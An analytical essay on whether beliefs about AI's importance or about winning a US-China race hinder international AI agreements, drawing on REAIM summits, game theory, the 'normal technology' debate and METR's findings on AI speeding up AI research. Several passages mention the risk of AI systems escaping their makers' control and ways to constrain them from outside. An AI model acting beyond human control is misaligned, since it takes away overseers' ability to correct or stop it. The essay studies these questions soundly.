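# Whether beliefs about AI's impact or about winning a race block international coordination

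## What coordination on AI involves and how a belief could prevent it

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which governments adjust their AI policies to each other's, from a hotline for incidents to a binding limit on what anyone may build. People who want more coordination often blame two beliefs for the lack of it: that AI will change little, so there is not much to coordinate about, and that one's own country will win a race to build advanced AI, so a deal would only give away its lead. Others argue that distrust and the difficulty of checking whether the other side keeps its word matter more than either belief. Whether a belief is true is a separate question from whether it makes a leader less willing to cooperate, since even a mistaken belief can prevent a good agreement.

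In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse "Pathways to Action", the closing document of the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Although the document was not legally binding, only 40 of the 85 states present had endorsed it by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. More than 60 states had endorsed the equivalent document in 2024.

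Beliefs about AI could lead to such a refusal. An official who thought AI would matter little on the battlefield might not have bothered with the document, and one who thought American forces were far ahead might have thought common rules would help everyone behind them. People at the summit gave different explanations. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several attendees, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. In Dawn's copy of the same Reuters story, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments did not want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. His explanation is closer to a belief about AI, though it is at least as much a belief about the adversaries.

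### Three levels of coordination

How much a belief has to explain depends on how much the agreement would have cost.

Exchanging information is the least demanding level of coordination. Governments talk and tell each other when something goes wrong, but each still builds what it likes. The main recent example came out of the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the two sides agreed on a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain.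 On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched the dialogue.

Governments give up more when they adopt common practices, which are shared rules on how they build or use AI, such as testing systems before release or keeping a human in control of weapons. Development continues, but following the rules takes time and money and means forgoing some uses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines this trade-off for companies. Testing and safety research use up resources, and a developer that does them may also lose the advantage of being first. The paper adds that being first is not always an advantage, and when it isn't, a cautious developer gives up much less. The REAIM documents also set out common practices, but in a weak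 form, since nobody enforces them.

Limits on development, such as a slowdown or a moratorium on some class of system, are the most demanding level of coordination. A party that accepts them gives up the chance of a lead and may fall behind if the other side cheats. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), this is the standard complaint, and critics may grant that a mutual halt would be good for everyone and still think each state has reason to carry on.

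A belief could easily rule out a moratorium but not a hotline, so a claim that some belief "blocks coordination" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of coordination. The levels may also be connected. *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 workshop, recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to build precedent and infrastructure for later. If this is right, a belief that blocks even low-stakes agreements also makes later, higher-stakes ones harder to reach. But a low-stakes agreement could also become a substitute for a higher-stakes one.

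### Four expectations about AI

"Beliefs about AI" is too coarse a phrase to test. It covers at least four expectations, and a leader can hold almost any combination of them:

- how much AI will change the economy, military power or society;
- how dangerous it is, including the chance that people lose control of a system and cannot stop or correct it;
- how likely one's own side is to get to advanced AI first;
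- how much better off the winner would be than the loser, which is the winner's advantage.

Roussel and colleagues make a similar separation in their model of two states deciding whether to race. The model has separate variables for the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. They note that states decide based on how they perceive these things. The political scientist Robert Jervis had made the general point decades earlier, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

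People most often confuse the belief that AI is dangerous with the belief that it will bring great change. Suppose a president thinks AI will do for the economy roughly what electricity did, and that engineers will learn to fix its failures as they did the fires and shocks of early wiring. This president expects enormous change and very little danger. Technical standards and an incident hotline might well appeal to the president, but a moratorium would seem like a ban on power stations.

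Even if AI changes a great deal, coming first may not bring a large prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. A government can also badly want to win without expecting anything like superintelligence. Some advisers in the Trump administration have dismissed the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, is close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they still talk about winning, by which they mean that the world should run on American technology.

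People can also agree about a technology and disagree about how bad losing would be. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would make catastrophe almost certain.

### Two routes from belief to refusal

A state that expects AI to have little impact could refuse an agreement because it seems not worth the trouble. Negotiations take up staff and political attention, and the state would expect to gain little in return. A similar reluctance arises even over small sums. RSIS attributes the A Coruña document's lack of a permanent dialogue mechanism and an expert network to states' wariness about the resources such bodies need.

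But a leader who expects little from AI also has little to lose by signing an agreement. Katzke and Futerman observe that a state unaware of a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would have no motive to race for it. Low expectations therefore remove a reason to refuse as well as a reason to agree. They seem more likely to produce indifference than resistance, and an indifferent government may sign an agreement because an ally or trading partner cares about it.

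Expecting to win can prevent coordination in a different way, by making an agreement seem like a real sacrifice. A leader who thinks their side will probably win, and that winning is worth a great deal, sees a limit on development as giving up a likely win for a promise. Both beliefs are necessary, because a probable win is not much to give up if the winner gains little. Their effect can disappear if the leader also thinks the system might escape its makers' control, since the winner may then come to regret winning.

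Jervis argued that states that could withstand being cheated find it easier to trust others, since they can wait and see what the other side does. A government with a long lead is in a similar position, because it could sign a deal, catch a violation late and still recover. A government confident of winning therefore expects to give up more by signing, but also sees less risk in it. Working out which effect is larger would take a more careful model.

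Fear of losing can also drive a race, even without any confidence in winning. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally ruinous whether or not China controls it. A government that cares above all about its own survival then goes ahead, since a 10% chance of ruin is better than a 20% chance. If Washington put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, the same reasoning would favour holding back, so the choice in this case depends on what it expects its rival to do.

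### Prisoner's dilemma, trust dilemma and security dilemma

International relations scholars describe such situations with a few standard games. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (go their own way at the other's expense).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Rational players who play only once will both defect. Jervis adds that cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely.

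A trust dilemma is more favorable to cooperation. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, and leaves only out of fear that another hunter is about to.

The two games differ in the order of the top two outcomes, shown here as one player ranks them:

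| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | best | second |
| I defect, the other cooperates | second | best |
| Both defect | third | third |
| I cooperate, the other defects | worst | worst |

That small swap changes what a negotiator has to do. In a trust dilemma, the negotiator only has to convince each side that the other will cooperate. That doesn't help in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate gains most by defecting. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties. The four expectations determine how a leader ranks the outcomes. A leader who sees a great prize and little danger will probably rank a solo lead first, while one who fears the technology may rank joint restraint first. Two opposing leaders can even disagree about which game they are playing.

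The security dilemma makes cooperation harder in either game. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies, whatever Britain intended. States that want only to be left alone can therefore alarm one another into an arms race.

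### The origin of the concern about race beliefs

Jervis mentions in a footnote a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It left out the case in which neither built. People who assume there is a race may not think of restraint as an option, which is another way a belief can prevent agreement.

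Worry that beliefs about a race could hinder cooperation on AI dates from 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China set itself the goal of global leadership by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They thought either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would favour collaboration. In slides from about the same period, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a race to AGI might be started by the impression that AGI was imminent and the idea that there would be no room for many winners, and added that "beliefs matter". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington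 think tank, called the arms-race story a mistaken view of the risks and a source of new ones.

The fear is that one government's talk of a race will persuade another that it is in one, and so become self-fulfilling. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Transformer recounts one example, from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House had published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

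### What would count as evidence

The reasons leaders give are the easiest evidence to find, but also the weakest. Talk of a race is useful to people who want contracts, subsidies or lighter regulation. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A politician who has already decided against a deal, for whatever reason, can use the same language. Stated reasons are stronger evidence when giving them harms the speaker's interests, or when they appear in private records written before the decision.

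A change in belief followed by a change in policy is better evidence, provided that little else changed in between. The REAIM summits show how hard that condition is to meet. China endorsed the 2023 document but declined those of 2024 and 2026. The United States endorsed the first two but declined the third. To attribute China's change to beliefs about AI, one would have to show that views in Beijing shifted between 2023 and 2024. The United States declined after a new administration had taken office, bringing new ideas about AI but also new disputes with the European governments at the summit.

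Experiments avoid this problem. A researcher can give some participants a reason to expect victory, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group accept the same agreement. But students, survey respondents and even retired officials are not heads of government with careers at stake. Simulation games come a little closer to real decisions, but their samples are small and their designers influence the results a good deal.

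In other cases, the belief was present and governments cooperated anyway. One such case refutes the claim that a belief makes agreement impossible, but it doesn't show that the belief had no effect, because without it the parties might have agreed on something more ambitious. The September 2026 summit is ambiguous in this way. Trump agreed to the incident channel even though, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes, he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But the channel requires very little of him, so his consent to it is a poor guide to how he would respond to a proposal to slow AI development.

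## The view that AI will change too little to need coordination

Few well-known AI sceptics say that AI will change little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists most closely associated with the sceptical side, compare AI to electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they forecast large effects that take decades to arrive, with people in control throughout. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and added, "We're not AI skeptics." So the two expect what other writers call transformative AI, but they expect it to come slowly and stay manageable.

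A government that accepted this argument would still have to decide which agreements to sign, and its choice would depend on which part of the argument it relied on.

### Why better models might not change much for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and their use gradually spreads through the economy, a process economists call diffusion. A laboratory can greatly speed up invention without speeding up the later stages.

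Their main precedent is the electric factory. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned the whole building around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers, and they would have had to make these changes even with a better dynamo.

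Some of the limits on speed come from the danger of mistakes. AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced more data and the data improved the driving, but that took over two decades because each version had to be safe enough for real roads. Other limits come from institutions. Organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, regulations restrict what data they may share, and no society will let anyone run drug trials or try out economic policies at the speed of a computer.

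Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the usual evidence of rapid progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall, which is what language models do best. Automating work such as preparing legal filings would change the profession most, but that work is hard to grade because it has no single right answer. Tests therefore tend to cover the tasks whose automation would change the profession least.

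The electricity precedent may not fully apply to AI. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers cost much more, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spend using each. Individuals can take up AI quickly even if institutions change slowly, since a hospital needs years to reorganise around a chatbot that a person can try in a minute.

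### Who bears the harm of unsafe AI

The essay's argument about arms races bears more directly on coordination, and it doesn't depend on AI having a slow impact. Narayanan and Kapoor define an arms race as rivals deploying ever more powerful AI without adequate oversight. Companies in other industries have often raced this way. Steamboat operators and meatpackers neglected safety because other people bore the consequences of accidents, and the companies stopped when regulators made them bear those consequences themselves.

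The incentives between countries look different. If a government lets hospitals or airlines use unreliable AI, the accidents happen mostly at home, so it has its own reason to regulate, whatever its rivals do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with nuclear technology: countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, where the local risk caused a backlash that held the industry back. If they are right, each country benefits from its own caution, so regulating AI accidents is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma and doesn't require a treaty.

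As evidence, they note that talk of a race with China had not stopped regulation. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. The talk was mostly about building models, and they saw no matching rush to use AI carelessly. They grant that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its industry win, but as of April 2025 they saw no sign of this.

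This is a good reason to think that countries need less coordination on ordinary product safety than people often assume, but it leaves out much of AI policy. The essay sets military AI aside as a subject that needs its own analysis, and its argument about local harm doesn't cover cyberattacks on other countries. Governments have the most to negotiate about in these two areas. The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it looks, because even a mostly local risk gave governments a reason to exchange information. Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor drifted across much of Europe in 1986, and within five months governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

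### The critique of a strategy built on AGI

Some foreign policy writers reach similar conclusions when they consider national strategy. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the limitations of current AI make superintelligence unlikely in the near term. They want the United States to concentrate on getting existing AI into wide use across government and industry. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports their view that Washington and Silicon Valley are entranced by AGI, while China works on steady improvement and adoption, especially in robotics.

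Others doubt that AGI would bring a lasting advantage even if someone built it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AGI would not be a "static superweapon" because competitors would copy it, much as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from 12–14 months, even though Washington tightened chip export controls over the same period. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, object that the word "race" suggests a finish line. They think American superiority in AI helps at the margin but doesn't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to other technologies.

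*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls "AI 2027" "speculative science fiction". "AI 2027" is a widely read story in which AI takes over AI research and the world ends up, by 2030, with either a careful slowdown or a disastrous race. A reader who agrees with the essay has one less motive for racing, but also loses the main reason for an agreement to slow down.

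Their view does not commit these writers to cooperation with China. Horowitz and Kahn warn in their subtitle that America is falling behind in "the real AI race", which they see as a race to adopt AI rather than to invent it. This view could still make some agreements easier. A country gains from using AI well even if its rival does the same, and there is no single moment at which one side wins, so a country gives up very little by agreeing to a hotline or a rule about weapons. A limit on development would look worse to these writers, because it might hold back useful products to guard against a danger they consider remote.

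### China's AI+ plan

Critics of American strategy often cite China as the country that already holds this view. Their main evidence is "AI+", the Chinese government's plan to spread AI through the economy. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a newsletter essay on the economics of AI, gives the plan's targets as 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and concludes that China "is not racing to AGI". Asia Times says more carefully that Beijing gives priority to rapid deployment in manufacturing, logistics, city systems and education, while "not ignoring advanced research".

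The targets are good evidence that the government wants to measure use. According to the same article, China also leads the world in adopting industrial robots, so the emphasis on use goes beyond documents.

Some evidence counts against the stronger reading that Chinese leaders regard AI only as a means of growth. China set a goal of global leadership in AI in 2017, and its companies could hardly have come within a few months of the leading American models without trying to. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, carried an essay warning that runaway AI progress could threaten human survival. China may also emphasize deployment because it cannot buy enough advanced chips, which gives it a reason to get the most out of the models it has, whatever it expects from AGI.

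The people who describe China this way are also mostly arguing about what America should do, and their case depends on China having chosen differently. The AI+ plan shows where Beijing puts its effort, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing expects AI to become. If the growth-first reading is correct, the Chinese government would probably want common technical standards and access to foreign chips, and would question the purpose of a moratorium.

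### Little, slowly, or not dangerous

People often confuse three claims: that AI will have little impact, that it will have a large impact but slowly, and that it will have a large impact without being dangerous. These claims have quite different consequences for the three levels of coordination.

| Belief about AI | Exchanging information | Common practices | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
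| It will matter little | Harmless, but hardly worth the staff time | Not worth much effort, for or against | Pointless, but cheap to accept |
| It will matter greatly, but slowly | Useful, and there is time to set it up | Useful where harm crosses borders | Too early, though not too early to discuss |
| It will matter greatly and is not dangerous | Useful for ordinary accidents | Useful for trade and reliability | A large cost for no benefit |

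A government that expects little from AI has no strong objection to coordination. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it saw little military use for them, and a state could give up advanced AI for a similar reason. Belief in slow change mildly favours negotiation, because treaties take years and starting early has few drawbacks. Only the belief that AI will be enormously important and harmless clearly rules out a form of coordination, namely a moratorium. Donald Trump, who wants to win the race and dismisses the dangers, is closer to that belief than to the view that AI will matter little.

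Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's effects will come slowly and that people can keep AI under control. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that their arguments for these two claims barely overlap. A reader can therefore accept one claim and reject the other. The economic argument is that better models do not remove the obstacles to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems from outside, by auditing them, restricting their access and building in automatic shut-offs, even if nobody manages to give the systems the right goals.

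The journalist Derek Thompson did roughly that, agreeing that the economic effects would be slow but expecting AI to become dangerous quickly in areas such as hacking and biology. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although their case for slow change rests on how long organisations take to adopt technology, "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". In their view, people are protected from misuse by a favourable balance between attack and defence, and by resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think the balance might tip towards attackers for a time, and they consider schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

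This gives people who believe in slow change a reason to want agreements on cyberattacks, and some of them do want cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 essay that cooperation "must also play an important role" in competition between countries, and they list more of it among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. The same list includes early warning systems and compulsory incident reporting, both of which would work better across borders, but they propose no particular agreement. Horowitz and Kahn were more specific in 2021, when they argued for confidence-building measures on military AI, which are modest agreements that lower the risk of accidents and misreadings between armed forces.

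The sceptics don't support limits on AI development. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI safety doesn't require "any extraordinary steps like pausing AI". The essay also advises policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning the use of licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download to limit who has powerful AI. This position follows partly from the sceptics' forecast, because someone who doesn't expect superintelligence sees less to contain.

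The best-known sceptics also oppose limits for reasons that would apply even if their forecast were wrong. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as they fall. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also mean that a single leak or failure could do great damage. Kapoor and Narayanan add that rival states can match the best models within months, so nonproliferation delays them only briefly, and that AI lacks a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors could monitor. Someone who fears superintelligence could accept all of these points and reject a moratorium as unenforceable.

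### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

New evidence casts doubt on the forecast, mainly at the stage of invention. Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. They examined internal benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI usage, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

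The central measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

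The size of the effect depends on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help other developers speed up. However, the investigators do not seem to have set out to find this result, since Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported on tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

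How far the acceleration will go is much less certain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) granted that AI might one day speed up work on new methods without limit, but thought a gradual rise in automation was more likely than a single moment when AI starts to improve itself. METR's figures are so far consistent with both views, since a doubled pace could be one step in a gradual rise or the start of a runaway one.

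Narayanan and Kapoor had an answer to evidence like METR's before it appeared. In their 2025 guide they wrote that neither the disappointing release of GPT-5 nor a hypothetical breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their view. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so faster invention only adds to the number of inventions waiting to be adopted. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, the kind they think least informative about real work.

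Some evidence on adoption supports them. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson accepted their account of the labour market because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, described people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

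The reply is therefore strong on wages and productivity. But the guide also said that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human help, and METR's findings make that much harder to believe. The guide said in a footnote that its view was more likely to be wrong if such a process began. By July 2026, Narayanan was stating this exception prominently. He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as the example, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

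The reply is weakest on security. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new model, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency can start using it the week it comes out. Rapid invention can therefore change what governments have to fear from one another long before it affects economic growth, so a government that could reasonably plan for decades of gradual change in its economy could not do the same for its defence.

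### Low expectations and willingness to cooperate

Even if the forecast is too low, there is little sign that it has made governments less cooperative. Showing that it has would require an example of a government that turned down an agreement because it thought AI was unimportant. The refusals at A Coruña don't fit, because people there talked about transatlantic tension and adversaries, and a government that worries about restricting itself against an adversary presumably thinks the technology matters.

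Expecting AI to have only modest effects might even ease the rivalry with China. Kapoor and Narayanan quote Thompson as saying that he could understand treating AI as a normal technology and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. A government that held this view would have one fewer dispute with Beijing, but it would also be less interested in joint safety measures.

A higher estimate of AI's importance doesn't reliably lead to cooperation either. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI is a break with past technologies, and concludes that it is therefore more important than ever that the West "maintains control over the direction of this technology" and does not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. If campaigners convince an indifferent leader that AI will transform the world, that leader could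 want to build it first, unless they also convince the leader that it is dangerous to whoever builds it.

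## The view that one side can win and so has no need of a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays he published in June 2024. He thought AI systems could be doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that huge numbers of them working in parallel could then fit a decade of progress into a year. He argued that the country that got there first would soon be too strong for its rivals to resist, so he wanted the American government to protect American AI labs from Chinese spies and take charge of the effort before China caught up.

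The full argument that a country can win, and so has no need of a deal, makes four claims:

1. Advanced AI gives its first owner a large and lasting advantage.
2. Our side is ahead and can stay ahead.
3. The winner can then deal with the dangers, or set the rules for everyone else.
4. An agreement now would give up the lead.

The conclusion depends on all four. For example, a country might be well ahead and still gain nothing by winning if it then lost control of the system. The argument also depends on there being a rival. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if China has no plans to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent reason to hurry.

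### What proponents mean by winning

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a version with more room for other countries, which he called an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

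Three months later, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, made the case to the incoming administration in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027 and saw a chance to establish "a historic advantage" for the United States and the free world.

The White House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", but its reasons for wanting to win and its plans for doing so depend little on superintelligence. It expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and to gain economically and militarily. To become that country, it wanted lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also wanted stricter enforcement of chip export controls and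 less Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Donald Trump on AI and co-signed the plan's introduction, judged the race by market share. He defended selling some Nvidia chips to China because he thought a ban would push Chinese developers towards Huawei. Amodei has long opposed such sales.

So two people who both want America to win can disagree about one of the most important policies in the contest, because they mean different things by winning. Amodei is thinking of a system that could change the balance of power between nations, while Sacks is thinking of customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count the contest for customers as a race to AGI. They argue that a race needs a finish line, and point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race.

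A country with most of the world's AI customers still has to live with a powerful China. Only people who believe the race has a decisive prize have reason to think the winner could stop negotiating altogether.

### Whether the first owner gets a lasting advantage

Aschenbrenner stated, "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." The reasoning is that AGI could do most of the work people do, including research, and that many copies working together would speed up science and economic growth. A country with far better technology and a far larger economy could turn both into military power. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei said more simply that a large number of very smart entities able to control anything virtual would be a source of great power.

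Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, gives a more concrete example. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself and combine them. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also thinks a government can deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks.

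This is a good reason to want to be first, but a head start in hacking falls far short of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would give anyone such an advantage. They describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, the leader can dominate everyone one level below. But the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, in which case a rival a few months behind would be quite safe.

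Military strength also depends on a lot besides software. Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that before a better model can become a fleet of drones, somebody has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the fighting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the slow progress of robotics compared with software as a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would quickly bring dominance on the battlefield. A nuclear-armed country that lost the race might also keep its deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power.

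However, a small lead might grow. If AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors, the side with the better systems also improves them faster, and a gap of months could become a gap of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but think it depends on whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find, which nobody knows. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes runaway growth harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether the gap is growing, since followers may be speeding up too.

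The other difficulty is that rivals would react, and the larger the prize looks, the more they will risk to stop anyone from winning it. A country that expected to fall under another's control within months would have strong reasons to sabotage the leading project, or even to fire missiles at its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could currently stop a well-equipped state from doing either.

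Anthropic makes a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner. It rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory", and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. This view is much more plausible, but it undermines the idea that the winner needs no deal. If the contest never ends, the country in second place keeps its missiles, hackers and AI laboratories, and the leader still needs a deal with it on all three.

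### How far ahead the United States is

American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but measurements of the gap have varied widely. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, relied on an early figure to argue that no lead in AI lasts. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the state newspaper China Daily gives a later one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The most recent is in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* ("Chinese models all fall out of the top 10: has the US-China AI gap widened again?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that uses the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

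| Date | Gap between the best American and Chinese models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2%, down from 9% thirteen months before | Abiri |
| January 2026 | 4 points on the Artificial Analysis index | Huxiu |
| June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May | ChinaTechNews |
| October 2026 | About 3% | China Daily |
| December 2026 | 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index | Huxiu |

These figures come from different tests, so a reader could pick one to support almost any view of the race. Even the two figures from Artificial Analysis are hard to compare, because the latest version of its index gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But some of the widening is recent and real. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Chinese models have also lost much of their price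 advantage. Huxiu cites Zhipu's GLM-5.4, which costs about five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and scores 15 points lower.

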